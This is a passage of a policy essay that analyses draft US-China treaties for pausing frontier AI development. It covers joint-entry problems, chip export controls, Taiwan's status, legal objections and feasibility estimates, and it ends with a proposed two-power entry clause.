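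Continued progress also makes the deal harder to sustain because the two economies may grow at different rates. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that the slowdown could still allow the economy to double every year. If the two countries' economies started equal, and one doubled each year while the other grew by half, the first would be more than twice as large after three years. The slower country would then have reason to leave before it fell too far behind, so Fearon's problem would return inside the agreement.

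*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see what every chip was doing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that transparency and the threat to computers would already improve on the present situation, and that governments could handle the rest case by case. That may be true of a dispute about one model, but it is less convincing for the pace of the slowdown, which determines how long the leader stays ahead and which the two countries would have opposite reasons to change.

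The same author conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would weaken considerably if China caught up, or if it failed to see how dangerous a gap of a few months could be. He added that American interest in a deal would then become more plausible. Joint entry requires both governments to want the treaty at the same time. If each is interested only while it is behind, the period when both would ratify may be short or may never come.

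The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, makes a pause depend on the level of danger rather than on a rival's entry. Developers working above a computing threshold would have to submit to audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks became unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger would find it easier to join, since no work stops until auditors find that danger. But the condition does not protect a country from pausing alone, and two rivals might interpret the same test results differently. A treaty could use both conditions, becoming binding once both rivals have joined and requiring a pause once the risks become unacceptable.

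### States outside the pair

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up. On these figures, a joint pause would gain roughly four times as much time, but much less than the decades they think the problem may require.

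These rough estimates measure how long others would take to reach a frontier that had stopped moving, and the authors say it is unclear how far that frontier is from superintelligence. A third country might need longer than its present lag suggests, because it would have less to learn from leaders that had stopped. But if algorithms kept improving elsewhere at the rate already mentioned, after two years such a country would need only a ninth as much computing power to match the frontier.

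The institute's answer is to control chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and making them depends on a few suppliers: TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and the two or three companies that dominate high-speed memory. A coalition that included these suppliers could deny chips to outsiders and let them rent computing only at monitored sites. The coalition would not need every government to ratify, so no third country could delay it.

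This argument is fairly strong for countries that have few chips and cannot make their own. It is weaker for countries that already own large clusters, because 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the ceiling in little more than a day. Smuggling also weakens the argument. The institute thinks that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably reached China despite American controls, and such a wide range shows how poorly outsiders can count them. Chip controls also cannot replace Chinese entry, because China has begun to produce its own AI chips.

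Taiwan complicates the entry rule because a treaty on chips needs the cooperation of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party, let alone a required one. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear materials. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chips would let the AI treaty start without settling Taiwan's status, though it would also give Beijing some say over access to an industry that American companies depend on.

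The use of force against outsiders raises the most serious legal objection. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. Both drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject its use against a danger still years away. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined it because of an unlawful threat of force. A country that ratified after threats against its data centres could later argue that it had never been bound. Supporters of the drafts would reply that governments will act against such a danger anyway, and that MIRI at least tries to set out steps short of war and rules for a strike.

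Other governments may also ask why two countries should run the agreement. In the MIRI text, members outside the council have no vote on amendments, inspections or the list of permitted training methods. MIRI chose this for speed and because it thinks both powers would insist on control. China might find the arrangement embarrassing even though it would benefit, because it prefers to work through the United Nations. The book's draft gives every member a vote in an annual conference, which would probably attract more countries but be harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

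The most common complaint about the draft agreements is that they are not politically feasible. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Kratsios has since warned against global governance, and a foreign inspector's veto over American training runs would plainly be a form of it. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that Plan A's writers individually gave it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimated a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2% to 8% chance of a deal that lasts a decade without serious impairment. Semafor notes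 that advocates of faster AI development deny that the danger exists. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to join on any terms, whatever its rival did.

### A two-power entry clause

Negotiators who did want joint entry would have to write the missing clause themselves. In plain words, it could read as follows.

| Wording | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| This treaty binds neither the United States nor China until both have ratified it. It needs no other country's ratification. | Being bound alone, and vetoes by third countries |
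| Each government hands its signed ratification to the UN Secretary-General, who deposits both on the day the second one arrives. | Promises to follow that nobody can test |
| If both have not arrived within two years of signature, either government may take its document back and owes nothing further under the treaty. | Endless delay |
| Declarations and inspections begin on the day of deposit, and the ceiling on training begins 180 days later. In between, neither country's developers may start a run larger than their largest so far. | A ceiling that starts before anyone can check it, and a last-minute rush |
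| The same ceiling, counting rules and exemptions apply to both countries from the same day. | Joining without accepting a limit |
| A country that withdraws remains bound for 12 months. The other may lift the ceiling for its own developers as soon as it receives the notice, or if it is refused an inspection for ten days. | One-sided exit, and slow release after cheating |
| Other countries may join at any time. Members sell AI chips only for use at sites that the inspectors monitor. | Developers outside the pair catching up |

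The 180 days leave time for the MIRI agreement's 120-day inventory and two months of checks. The wait is also a risk for China, which would reveal where its chips were before American developers had to obey the ceiling. The two governments could reduce that risk by exchanging their lists site by site. A government that disliked what the first inspections found could still give notice of withdrawal before the ceiling began.

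Letting the other side resume at once makes leaving unattractive, because the departing country would have to hold back for a year while its rival did not. Even if it ignored that duty, its rival could respond without waiting for permission. The release after a refused inspection is open to abuse. The United States could demand entry to a Chinese military site that it knew China would never open, and use the refusal as an excuse to claim the release. A yearly limit on inspections, which both drafts set at 20, would not prevent this, since one refusal is enough. Negotiators would therefore have to agree in advance on a way to check sensitive sites without opening them fully, such as measuring the power that enters the building.
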